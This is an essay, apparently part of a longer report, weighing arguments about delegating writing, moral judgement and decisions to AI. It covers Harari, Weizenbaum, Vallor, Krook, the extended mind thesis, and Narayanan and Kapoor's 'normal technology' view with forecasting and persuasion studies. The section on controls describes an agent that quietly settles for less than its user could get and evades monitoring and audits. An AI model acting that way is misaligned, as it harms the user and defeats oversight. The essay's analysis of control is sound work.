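The linguist Naomi Baron, in *Why Human Writing Is Worth Defending In the Age of ChatGPT*, argues that people find out what they think by writing. Matthew Jockers, in *The Seductive Allure of Generative AI for Storytelling*, describes writing as decision-making, because a writer picks each word over a dozen plausible alternatives. He spent years using computers to find patterns in thousands of novels, and he thinks finding patterns is different from writing. Together, their points support the argument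 that someone who delegates a draft also delegates part of the thought, because people partly form a thought by choosing words for it.

Baron reports that when she described a sixteen-year-old chess player from India as "the new Indian wunderkind", Microsoft's editing software suggested replacing "Indian" with "Indigenous" or "Native American". She ignored the suggestion, but a less confident writer might have accepted it and made the sentence false.

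That suggestion was bad, but the argument is supposed to apply to good ones too. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler writes to her landlord herself. While looking for the right verb, she realises that this is the third breakdown in a year and that she actually wants a lower rent. If a chatbot had written her an excellent letter about the boiler, she might never have realised this.

People can also do their thinking outside of drafting, in rough notes or in conversation, which Plato's Socrates preferred to writing. A biologist may work out in Mandarin what her results mean and use AI only to put her conclusions into English. Editing a machine's draft also involves choosing words. Jockers himself accepts using AI to brainstorm and to diagnose problems in a story.

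Defenders of the argument can reply that an editor sees the choices already made in a draft but not the alternatives, so she has to notice what is missing. She also may not edit at all. Baron cites an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang in which 68% of participants submitted ChatGPT's first output unchanged. The researchers had set the tasks, though, so participants may have cared less about the text than they would about their own writing.

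The argument is strongest when writers do not yet know what they think, as in an essay, a diary or the interpretation of an experiment. It hardly applies to a parking appeal, and Baron accepts that most everyday writing is impersonal and that AI does it well. Biomedical researchers seem to do the opposite of what she would advise, since they use AI more in discussion sections, where they interpret their results, than in methods sections. Some of that use is probably to polish thoughts they already had.

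Baron also points out that learning to read changes the brain. Adults who learn late in life develop denser tissue in areas involved in reading. This is evidence about acquiring a skill, though, and doesn't show that a literate adult who delegates a memo thinks any less.

Some writing matters because of who wrote it. A student in one of Baron's studies complained that a message written with predictive text did not feel like hers. A chatbot could write a perfect letter of condolence, but the bereaved friend may mainly want to know that someone sat down and thought about her. This reason for keeping writing human holds even if the sender discovered nothing by writing. Jockers' complaint that AI fiction is competent but hollow is a weaker argument, because a single good AI novel would refute it.

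### Stories and who controls them

Stories can affect people who never chose to delegate anything. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an essay that first appeared in *The Economist* in April 2023, makes an argument with three premises:

1. Strangers cooperate in large numbers because they believe the same stories, including those behind money, nations, religions and laws.
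2. Whoever makes the stories that people believe influences what whole societies do.
3. AI can make new stories, which no earlier technology could.

He concludes that people could lose control of their culture, and of the institutions built on it, if AI comes to produce most of its stories.

Money is his clearest example. Banknotes are coloured paper, and more than 90% of money is only digital records, so its value depends on what people believe about it. But his second premise needs qualifying, because a story gives its author power only if people act on it. In *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, a World Economic Forum session at Davos in January 2026, he argued that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system. But a law binds people because a parliament passed it, however well or badly it is worded. AI gains influence over the law when legislators pass a text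 they have not read, or when a judge adopts reasoning she has not checked. They have then handed over the decision, which matters much more than handing over the writing.

Irene Tracey, the moderator at Davos, doubted that people would stop valuing human authors. Cars are faster than sprinters, she said, yet people still watch the Olympics. Harari answered that an investor would choose an AI adviser with better advice over a human one with a moving life story. His answer works for financial advice, because the client wants the returns, but is less convincing for novels, since many readers care that a person wrote them.

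Even if AI wrote most of the stories, it might only be serving its owners, who would still hold the power. Harari insists that AI is an agent, not a tool, and compares it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, reject this kind of language and hold that machines only execute processes. Harari's argument holds only if AI acts without its owners' approval and they cannot stop it, though the AI does not have to have a mind.

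Harari compares AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, according to an old story, were hired by a British king to fight his enemies and took the country for themselves. But the mercenaries had their own weapons and wanted land, while a chatbot runs on the computers of a company that trains it, sets its rules and can withdraw it. Harari himself often describes the danger in terms of who controls AI. At Davos he predicted that AI systems working in most countries would be loyal to a corporation or government abroad, probably in the United States or China. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in a Slovenian weekly, introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots.

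One of the main cases in Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, suggests that power lies with the owners of AI systems. Facebook's algorithms helped spread hatred of Myanmar's Rohingya minority before the army's campaign against them in 2017. Harari emphasises that the algorithms selected these posts and that nobody at Facebook had programmed them to promote hatred. But Facebook's managers had set the algorithms to keep users engaged, profited when they did, and could have changed that goal. They had the power and failed to supervise how their system used it. A company that tried and failed to stop its own system from spreading a story would be better evidence of machine power.

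Owners might also lose control of the machines even if the machines never develop goals of their own. In a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, Harari imagined financial and political systems that no person could understand. The Romanian report *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni* quotes him comparing people in that position to cows, whose lives depend on bond markets they know nothing about. The owners of such a system would still collect its profits, but they could no longer predict the effects of their own instructions. This is a forecast, and The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he told a London audience in October 2026 that people were still in control.

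If the power lies with AI's owners for now, asking people to write more of their own stories would do little about it, and regulating the companies would do more. The first regulation Harari proposed in 2023 would require AI systems to disclose that they are AI.

### Decisions that someone must answer for

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached his view after seeing how people treated ELIZA, his 1966 chatbot. ELIZA followed simple rules, and one of its scripts imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. IBM's *Efek ELIZA* retells how his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

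Some psychiatrists hoped that programs like this could one day treat patients, which appalled Weizenbaum. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain things, even if they can. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought it was wrong even to put the question that way.

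Applied to a court, his argument is roughly that a judge who sends someone to prison should understand what prison means to a person. People understand this partly because they have bodies, families and limited years to live. The defendant also deserves a decision from someone who can answer for it. A computer has not lived a human life and cannot answer for anything, so by this argument it should not pass sentence, even if its sentences match those of the best judges.

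This principle may harm some defendants. If a machine convicted fewer innocent people than human judges do, keeping the judges would send some people to prison whom the machine would have rightly acquitted. Weizenbaum's defenders can reply that a defendant is entitled to more than accuracy, including the right to demand reasons, contest them before someone capable of admitting a mistake, and see that person face consequences for misconduct.

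But people can answer for decisions they did not make alone. A minister answers for thousands of decisions by civil servants. A judge could answer for a ruling drafted by AI if she understood it and was free to change it. If she signed it without understanding it, she would be responsible in name only. This part of the argument supports keeping an informed person responsible for every grave decision, while still allowing a good deal of delegation.

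Wood and Rebera defend the other part, about understanding, by arguing that nobody can reduce good practical judgement to rules. If someone could, they say, developers would probably have built the rules into machines already. In their example, a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target but misses a moral reason not to shoot him. However, language models learn from huge numbers of examples rather than a rule-book, so they might pick up some judgement that nobody can write down. Testing would have to show whether they do, but even a machine that passed could not take the blame for a death. Wood and Rebera still think that soldiers with sound character and enough knowledge of such a system can use it responsibly.

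### Moral judgement as a practised skill

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, worries that people who stop making such decisions will lose the skill of making them well. In a 2015 article on "moral deskilling", she extended to ethics the observation that craft workers lost their skills when machines took over their work. Like Aristotle, she holds that people learn to judge well by practice, much as they learn to play an instrument. If automated weapons and care robots make the decisions that people would have practised on, fewer people will learn to judge well. So people have a reason to keep making some of these decisions even when a machine would make them just as well.

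A woman caring for her elderly father gradually learns when to insist that he go for a walk and when to leave him in peace. If a robot looked after him instead, even perfectly, she would not learn this, and she might be less able to help her husband twenty years later.

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor adds a second concern, about where AI gets its judgements. She compares today's systems to mirrors because they reflect patterns in what people have written and done. People have often made moral progress by rejecting something most earlier writers accepted, as the opponents of slavery did. A society that relied on AI for moral judgement could find this harder. This concern is about the quality of AI's moral judgement, so it would weaken if AI systems proved good at finding faults in accepted views.

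Ordinary life offers more moral decisions than anyone could delegate, which is one reason to doubt the argument from practice. Practice can also make people worse. An official who has turned down benefit claims for twenty years may mainly have learned to be suspicious. Vallor herself accepts that technology can build moral skill as well as erode it, and a chatbot that asked the official awkward questions might improve his judgement.

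But this kind of skill seems fairly specific. Being a kind friend does not teach a nurse to recognise a patient who is too frightened to ask a question. A profession that delegated its first judgements to AI could rely on its experienced members for some years and then struggle to replace them. It would also need people with that skill to check the AI. This argument is an analogy with other skills, and it is harder to test than most claims about deskilling because people disagree about which moral judgements are correct.

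### Better decisions made by someone else

Joshua Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that is smarter than people at almost everything and always acts in their interests. He thinks people would lose their autonomy anyway. Once the AI reliably made better decisions, each person would have to choose between deciding for herself with worse results and obeying the AI, which would mean no longer running her own life.

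Krook compares obedience to conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the money, property and personal choices of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under her father's conservatorship from 2008 to 2021, and toured the world while he controlled her finances and daily schedule. Krook suggests that AI could put everyone in this position for their own good. The comparison conveys how it feels to lose control of one's life, but it is less useful for testing the dilemma because Spears disputed that the arrangement served her.

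Krook also assumes that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. If that were true, there would be no dilemma, since everyone should accept worse results to keep their autonomy. But the assumption is too strong, because patients let an anaesthetist choose the dose and lose nothing they should regret. Krook supports it with an example from American slavery. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were happy, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody without freedom can be truly happy, but Douglass's reply shows only that the slaveholders were wrong about the facts. The case against slavery never depended on Krook's conclusion.

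In some decisions, making the choice is part of the result, so an AI that chooses for someone can't achieve the same result more efficiently. A quicker route to an airport is obviously better for a traveler even if she didn't choose it, but it's much less clear that a marriage could be better for her in the same way. Krook mentions that the head of the dating app Bumble has explored having users' chatbots date each other to see who is compatible. Both people still choose if the app only suggests a partner, but if it made the choice for them, neither would have what most people want from a marriage, which includes having chosen the other person and been their choice. Similarly, a citizen whose AI voted for her would not have taken part in the election, even if its vote matched her interests perfectly.

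The premise also assumes a standard for what counts as a better choice. A route can be judged by travel time, but a career has to be judged by what the person values, and she learns this partly by choosing a job and finding out that she hates it. An AI that had made every choice for her since childhood could draw only on preferences that she had never tested or that it had given her. Krook quotes John Stuart Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree that must grow on all sides according to its inner forces, rather than to a machine built after a model.

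Krook considers the objection that handing over decisions can clearly be good. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found that Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. He replies by imagining a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. But drivers injure other people, which justifies limits on driving even if machines don't know best how drivers should live. A car that overruled its owner only to protect her from a risk she had accepted would be closer to what he fears.

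The dilemma also leaves out taking advice. Someone can ask the AI, listen to its reasons and then decide. She might follow its advice nearly every time and still be free, as long as she can stop. Krook himself cites a definition of freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. By that definition, a slave with a kind master is unfree because the master could turn cruel and the slave could not leave. A person who can dismiss her adviser whenever she likes is freer than Spears, who needed a court to release her from her guardian.

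Krook's answer lies in two of his other predictions, that institutions will favour AI's decisions and resist human ones, and that people will lose the ability to decide. An insurer might, for example, charge a customer more for ignoring an AI's health advice, and after years of following it she might not know when to ignore it. If both things happened, following advice would become something like obedience. The dilemma therefore depends less on how good AI's decisions are than on whether people lose the skill to decide and whether delegation can be reversed, which are questions of fact.

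### Deliberate limits

In his November essay, Rodrik concludes that people must restrain their use of AI. He compares it to performance-enhancing drugs, whose benefits come first and whose harm comes later. He also recalls Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The essay contains no evidence of delayed harm, so the comparison with drugs is a prediction. It fits best where people value an activity partly for its own sake. Sports ban doping because a race is supposed to test the runners, but a patient doesn't mind if her surgeon's precision comes from a machine. Rodrik mentions mathematicians who signed a joint letter about AI and feared losing "conceptual understanding and insight", which is much of the reason they look for proofs.

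Aditya Sinha, who works in public policy, replies in The New Indian Express' *Modern-day Ulysses on AI sea* that Odysseus needed his crew to restrain him, and they tied him tighter when he begged for release. A student with an essay due at midnight has no one to restrain her, so telling her to use less AI is unlikely to work. Sinha proposes that professions adopt rules like those for pilots, who must log three take-offs and landings every 90 days to carry passengers. Regulators could require lawyers, doctors and accountants to complete and log a certain number of drafts, cases or audits without AI.

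Such rules would suit Vallor's argument, because they protect practice and leave most of the work open to delegation. But clients would wait longer for the unaided work, and it might be worse. Sinha concedes that people gave up long division and remembering phone numbers without much harm, and that AI may turn out to be similar. However, he argues that long division was only a method, while people are now also handing over the judgement about which sum to do. He is also not confident that anyone would enforce the rules, because the teachers, examiners and senior partners responsible for doing so are tempted by AI too, and most of them like it.

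## The case that AI is a tool that extends human agency

The opposite case begins with Sinha's concession about long division and phone numbers. For centuries people have handed mental work to notebooks, maps and calculators, and most of them could do more afterwards. Defenders of AI see it as the latest such tool. In their view, a tenant who gets her boiler fixed with a chatbot's help has a warm flat again without losing anything she wanted to keep.

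### Plato's complaint about writing

Writing once faced much the same charge that people now bring against AI. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from around 370 BC, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invents letters and promises King Thamus that they will make his people wiser and improve their memory. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memory once they can rely on writing, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a text can't answer questions, so a reader who challenges it only gets the same words again.

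Readers today know this warning only because Plato wrote it down. Still, Thamus was partly right, and today's critics may be too. In the 1930s the American scholar Milman Parry recorded singers in Yugoslavia who had never learned to read. One of them, Avdo Međedović, dictated an epic of more than 12,000 lines, rebuilding it from stock phrases and scenes as he went. Hardly anyone who grew up with books can do this. Literate societies lost most of this skill but gained science, written law and letters, and few people would want to go back.

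The precedent therefore supports only the claim that a real loss of skill can be worth it. That depends on what people get in exchange and how badly they will miss the skill, and the history of writing isn't enough to settle that for AI. Some exchanges look worse in hindsight. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars after it adopted satellite navigation, then brought the lessons back in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could disrupt the signals.

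Socrates' complaint that writing can't answer questions doesn't apply to a chatbot. But a chatbot can also supply a thought that its user never had, while a scroll only stores what someone has already thought. The tenant is remembering with help when she looks up her notes about the boiler, but if she asks the chatbot to argue her case, it is less clear whether the argument is hers.

### Otto's notebook

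The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a way to think about such cases in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the facts he needs in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guided his actions just as the memory guided hers. They think it would be arbitrary to count only what is inside the head as part of the mind.

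If they are right, relying on a tool does not always mean handing something over. Otto has not delegated his memory to anyone, since the notebook is part of it, and a thief who took it would damage his mind. But Clark and Chalmers do not think that every tool qualifies. They point to four features of Otto's case:

1. He always has the notebook with him and rarely acts on such matters without it.
2. He can find the information easily.
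3. He trusts what he finds without checking it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, because people can pick up beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

A chatbot on a phone easily has the first two features for someone who uses it all day, but the trust condition is harder to meet. Chatbots sometimes invent facts, so a sensible user checks important answers, which makes the chatbot more like an adviser than a memory. A user who never checks meets the trust condition but is also the most exposed to automation bias. Otto can trust his notebook fairly safely because he wrote the entries himself.

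The fourth feature therefore matters more for AI than it did for notebooks. An argument the chatbot has just composed lacks this feature because the tenant has never seen it before. If the chatbot uses her own saved notes to remind her that the boiler first failed in March, that information has the feature. The same app can therefore serve as part of her memory at some times and as an outside adviser at others.

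Otto also controls what is in his notebook, whereas the company that runs a chatbot can withdraw it or change how it answers overnight. If a chatbot became part of somebody's mind, the company would have a power over her that the notebook's maker never had over Otto. The extended mind thesis is therefore at least as good a reason to protect users as to relax about AI.

Some philosophers, such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, reject the extended mind thesis. They argue that constantly using a tool doesn't make it part of one's mind. Even if they are right, the practical case for tools still holds, because Otto can use his notebook to find the museum whether or not it is part of his mind.

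Clark's "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (*Nature Communications*, 2025) applies his view to AI. He returns to the *Phaedrus* and replies that human thinking has always relied on things outside the brain, so it makes little sense to fear that AI will replace a purely biological thinker. Part of his evidence is a study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) of more than 5.8 million moves by professional players of the board game Go from 1950 to 2021. After AI programs overtook the best human players in 2016, the professionals made better moves and tried more new ones.

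Go players, though, have to learn because they study with a program and then compete without it, while nobody requires the tenant to write her next letter alone. Clark also wants people to get better at judging which tools to trust and when. This is sensible, but it means giving up the automatic trust that helped make Otto's notebook part of his mind.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this case to whole societies in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal", they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. The education writer Audrey Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*,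 treats the word as a rhetorical choice and rejects it. Narayanan and Kapoor openly offer it as a recommendation, as well as a description of today's AI and a prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to this power, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They think people lose control only if capable systems also gain a lot of power, and they would rather restrict what the systems can access than rely on giving them the right values.

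This answers only part of the argument about gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over power willingly, one useful task at a time. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi address another part in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They doubt that even AI with human-level general abilities would lead to a bureaucracy that runs without people. If they are right, governments would still need people and so would still have a reason to serve them.

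Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the large effects of AI to take decades, which would leave time to adjust. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity. Owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. They benefited fully only after they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

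Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

Within about three years of ChatGPT's release, most new biomedical papers showed signs of language models, so adoption in writing has not taken decades. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that polishing a paper changes little about how a laboratory works. But slow adoption protects institutions more than individual habits, and Baron and Vallor are worried about habits.

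Computer programming is a harder test for them, because AI already writes most of the code at some companies. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that the number of employed software engineers was still growing in 2026. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. Mounk asked whether companies designed around AI from the start might need far less human judgement. His challenge is fair, because today's employment figures mostly describe companies that were built around human staff.

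In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote he gave to machine-learning researchers in July, Narayanan himself limited the theory, arguing that it holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He also urged his audience to set clear boundaries instead of accepting that AI will do much of their work. His position is therefore closer to Rodrik's than the word "tool" suggests.

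His side also agrees on some points with people who expect much faster change, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by the two sides, states that AI mostly behaves like a normal tool until a much stronger general form appears. Both sides also expected that, until at least 2029, AI would remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability.

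### Control without approving every step

Narayanan and Kapoor see problems with both of the extremes that people often focus on when they discuss control over AI. They doubt that training alone can make a system safe enough to trust. They also think that requiring a person to approve everything a system does removes most of the benefit, so that people either approve without looking or lose out to less careful competitors.

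They recommend methods from older fields such as accident prevention and computer security. The tenant could apply several of them to the agent that handles her repairs. Least privilege means giving a system access only to what it needs, so the agent could read the landlord's emails but not open the tenant's bank account. Monitoring would alert her if the landlord mentioned eviction. A circuit breaker would stop the agent if it sent more than three letters in a day, and a fail-safe would make it send nothing if it could no longer open the tenancy agreement. She could keep its actions reversible by having it hold each letter for an hour, and she could audit a sample of its letters every month.

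These controls would let her stop approving each letter while limiting the damage from a bad one. They work best against mistakes that are easy to notice. An agent that always settled for slightly less than she could have got would trigger none of the alarms, and she might miss the pattern even in an audit.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mainly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive errors. Their main example is driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that self-interest fails when the harm falls on other people, as it did in meatpacking and mining until governments imposed safety rules. A car crash is easy to see and the victim knows whom to sue, but no company would face similar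 costs if culture gradually became less varied.

### The forecasting prediction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions support their view of control, because people can supervise AI more easily if AI alone is not much more capable than people who use it. If the predictions turn out to be wrong, that would count against their view.

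Computers win at chess because they calculate so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting is different, since chance limits what anyone can foresee and trained people are already close to the limit. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, helps to explain this. It is the squared gap between the probability that someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster puts it at *q*, her average score is

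(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Lower Brier scores are better. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average, while one who says 80% scores 0.22. More skill can remove only the 0.01 difference, because the remaining 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. Even a perfect AI could therefore barely beat experts whose forecasts were already close to the true probability.

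The evidence on AI forecasting changed quickly in 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own questions. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One man in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

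The Cup shows that AI can compete with good human forecasters. It is weaker evidence against the prediction itself, because the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, the contest did not pit AI against trained teams, and the questions covered oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak as well as politics. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies compares such tournaments to exhibitions.

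The July result is a closer test, and it does not contradict the prediction either. Parity here means the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the AI and the best human teams, as one would expect if both were near the limit. A clear AI lead would show that the limit was further away.

How predictable an event is depends on what the forecaster knows, so an AI that gathers more information than experts can manage may reduce errors that looked like pure chance. Telling the Future describes an AI agent that read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

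People may keep an advantage on harder questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that experts told him AI was probably still worse than the best people at conditional forecasts, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and companies often need such forecasts when they choose a policy. AI forecasts over several years also remain largely untested, because good AI forecasters have not existed long enough.

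Alexander criticised the prediction in 2025, arguing that evolution gives no special reason to expect people to be near the limit of forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that better polls, training and tools improve human ability, so biology alone does not determine it. They argued that AI can be one of those tools.

This is a good answer to the point about evolution, but it makes the prediction harder to test. A team that is allowed to use the best AI can always submit the AI's forecast unchanged, so it never has to do worse than the AI. A more informative test would be whether the team does better than the AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If the same becomes true of forecasting, people might still own the tool and choose the questions, but their judgement would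 add nothing to the answers.

### The persuasion prediction

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted opinions relative to that comparison group, and how much further AI shifted them.

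| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

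The researchers trace most of AI's advantage to speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones.

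These results undermine the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed matters little in most mental work and that people are already near the limit of persuasion. But in text conversations between strangers, speed mattered a great deal, and AI was much more persuasive than champion debaters.

The prediction, though, was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up. The fourth experiment came closer to testing this, because participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

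Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of test in 2025. Writing about an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus, they pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. That's a fair point, since someone who gives 21 pence to help children may well approve of having done so. A real test would have AI and people try to talk someone into handing over her savings, which few ethics committees would allow. So the prediction hasn't been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it.

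The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger by text. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

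In early September 2026, none of the essays that Narayanan and Kapoor listed as their most important in *At a glance* had a title about the new forecasting or persuasion results. Their earlier reply to Alexander suggests how they might respond. They wrote there that the core of their thesis is the long chain of steps between what AI can do and how it affects society, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. On that reading, the theory could survive the failure of both predictions. But an AI that can out-argue its supervisor is harder to supervise, and they had also said that control would be easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. Those fears now look better founded.

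In all four experiments, AI argued for the positions researchers gave it, so it was a tool in the ordinary sense. Such a tool extends the agency of the person who instructs it, and may reduce the agency of the person it argues with if she ends up believing something false. Hackenburg and colleagues add that AI companies could also gain power, because they can decide which positions their models defend.

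### Who gains access to expertise

The results that count against Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions are good news for people who could never afford an expert. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The canvassers in the donation experiment earned £140 an hour, a lot for a small charity. Cheap AI persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones, though the richer ones can use it too.

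Helping people write in a second language is one of AI's clearest benefits. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Tatsuya Amano and colleagues (2023) surveyed 908 environmental scientists. Non-native speakers reported about 2.5 times as many rejections because of their English as native speakers did, and 12.5 times as many requests to improve it. AI can remove much of this burden, which has nothing to do with the quality of the research. Many biomedical researchers already seem to use it for this.

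Blind people can now photograph a food label or a room and ask AI to describe it, where they might once have had to wait for a sighted person. In a 2024 study by Ricardo Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 16 blind and partially sighted people kept diaries for two weeks about using such an app. The participants found it useful even for avoiding dangerous objects, but on average they rated their satisfaction with its descriptions at only 2.76 out of 5. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a user who can't see the label still can't easily tell when the description is wrong, so she needs a more reliable system than a sighted user does.

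Legal help is scarce even in rich countries. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that people on low incomes got too little help or none with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. So for many tenants, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no adviser. But Narayanan and Kapoor themselves co-wrote a 2026 essay, "AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper". One obstacle is that landlords can use AI too. If both sides send longer letters and file more claims, the tenant may be no better off and the courts will be busier.

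People with access to advice also need to be able to use it well. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom were randomly given an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no clear difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse. The researchers' early analysis suggested that the struggling owners had asked for help with much harder problems.

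## The case for delegating selectively

The same AI adviser helped some Kenyan business owners and may have harmed others, so whether people should delegate to AI is probably too broad a question. People who hold a fourth position ask which tasks to delegate, who keeps the authority to decide, and how people can take a task back. They support permissions and stop buttons as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. But they also accept that some tasks are worth keeping even when AI does them well, and they try to work out which.

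### Four criteria

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), written by three Google DeepMind employees, lists eleven features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Three matter most here: how bad a failure would be, how far someone can undo the result, and how easily someone can check it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth criterion, whether a person values doing the task herself.

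The first three criteria fit into a simple calculation. Suppose that delegating a task saves *T* minutes and checking the result takes *R* minutes. The AI makes a serious mistake with probability *p*, the check catches it with probability *d*, and a mistake that slips through costs *L* minutes to put right. Delegating then saves time on average if

*T* > *R* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

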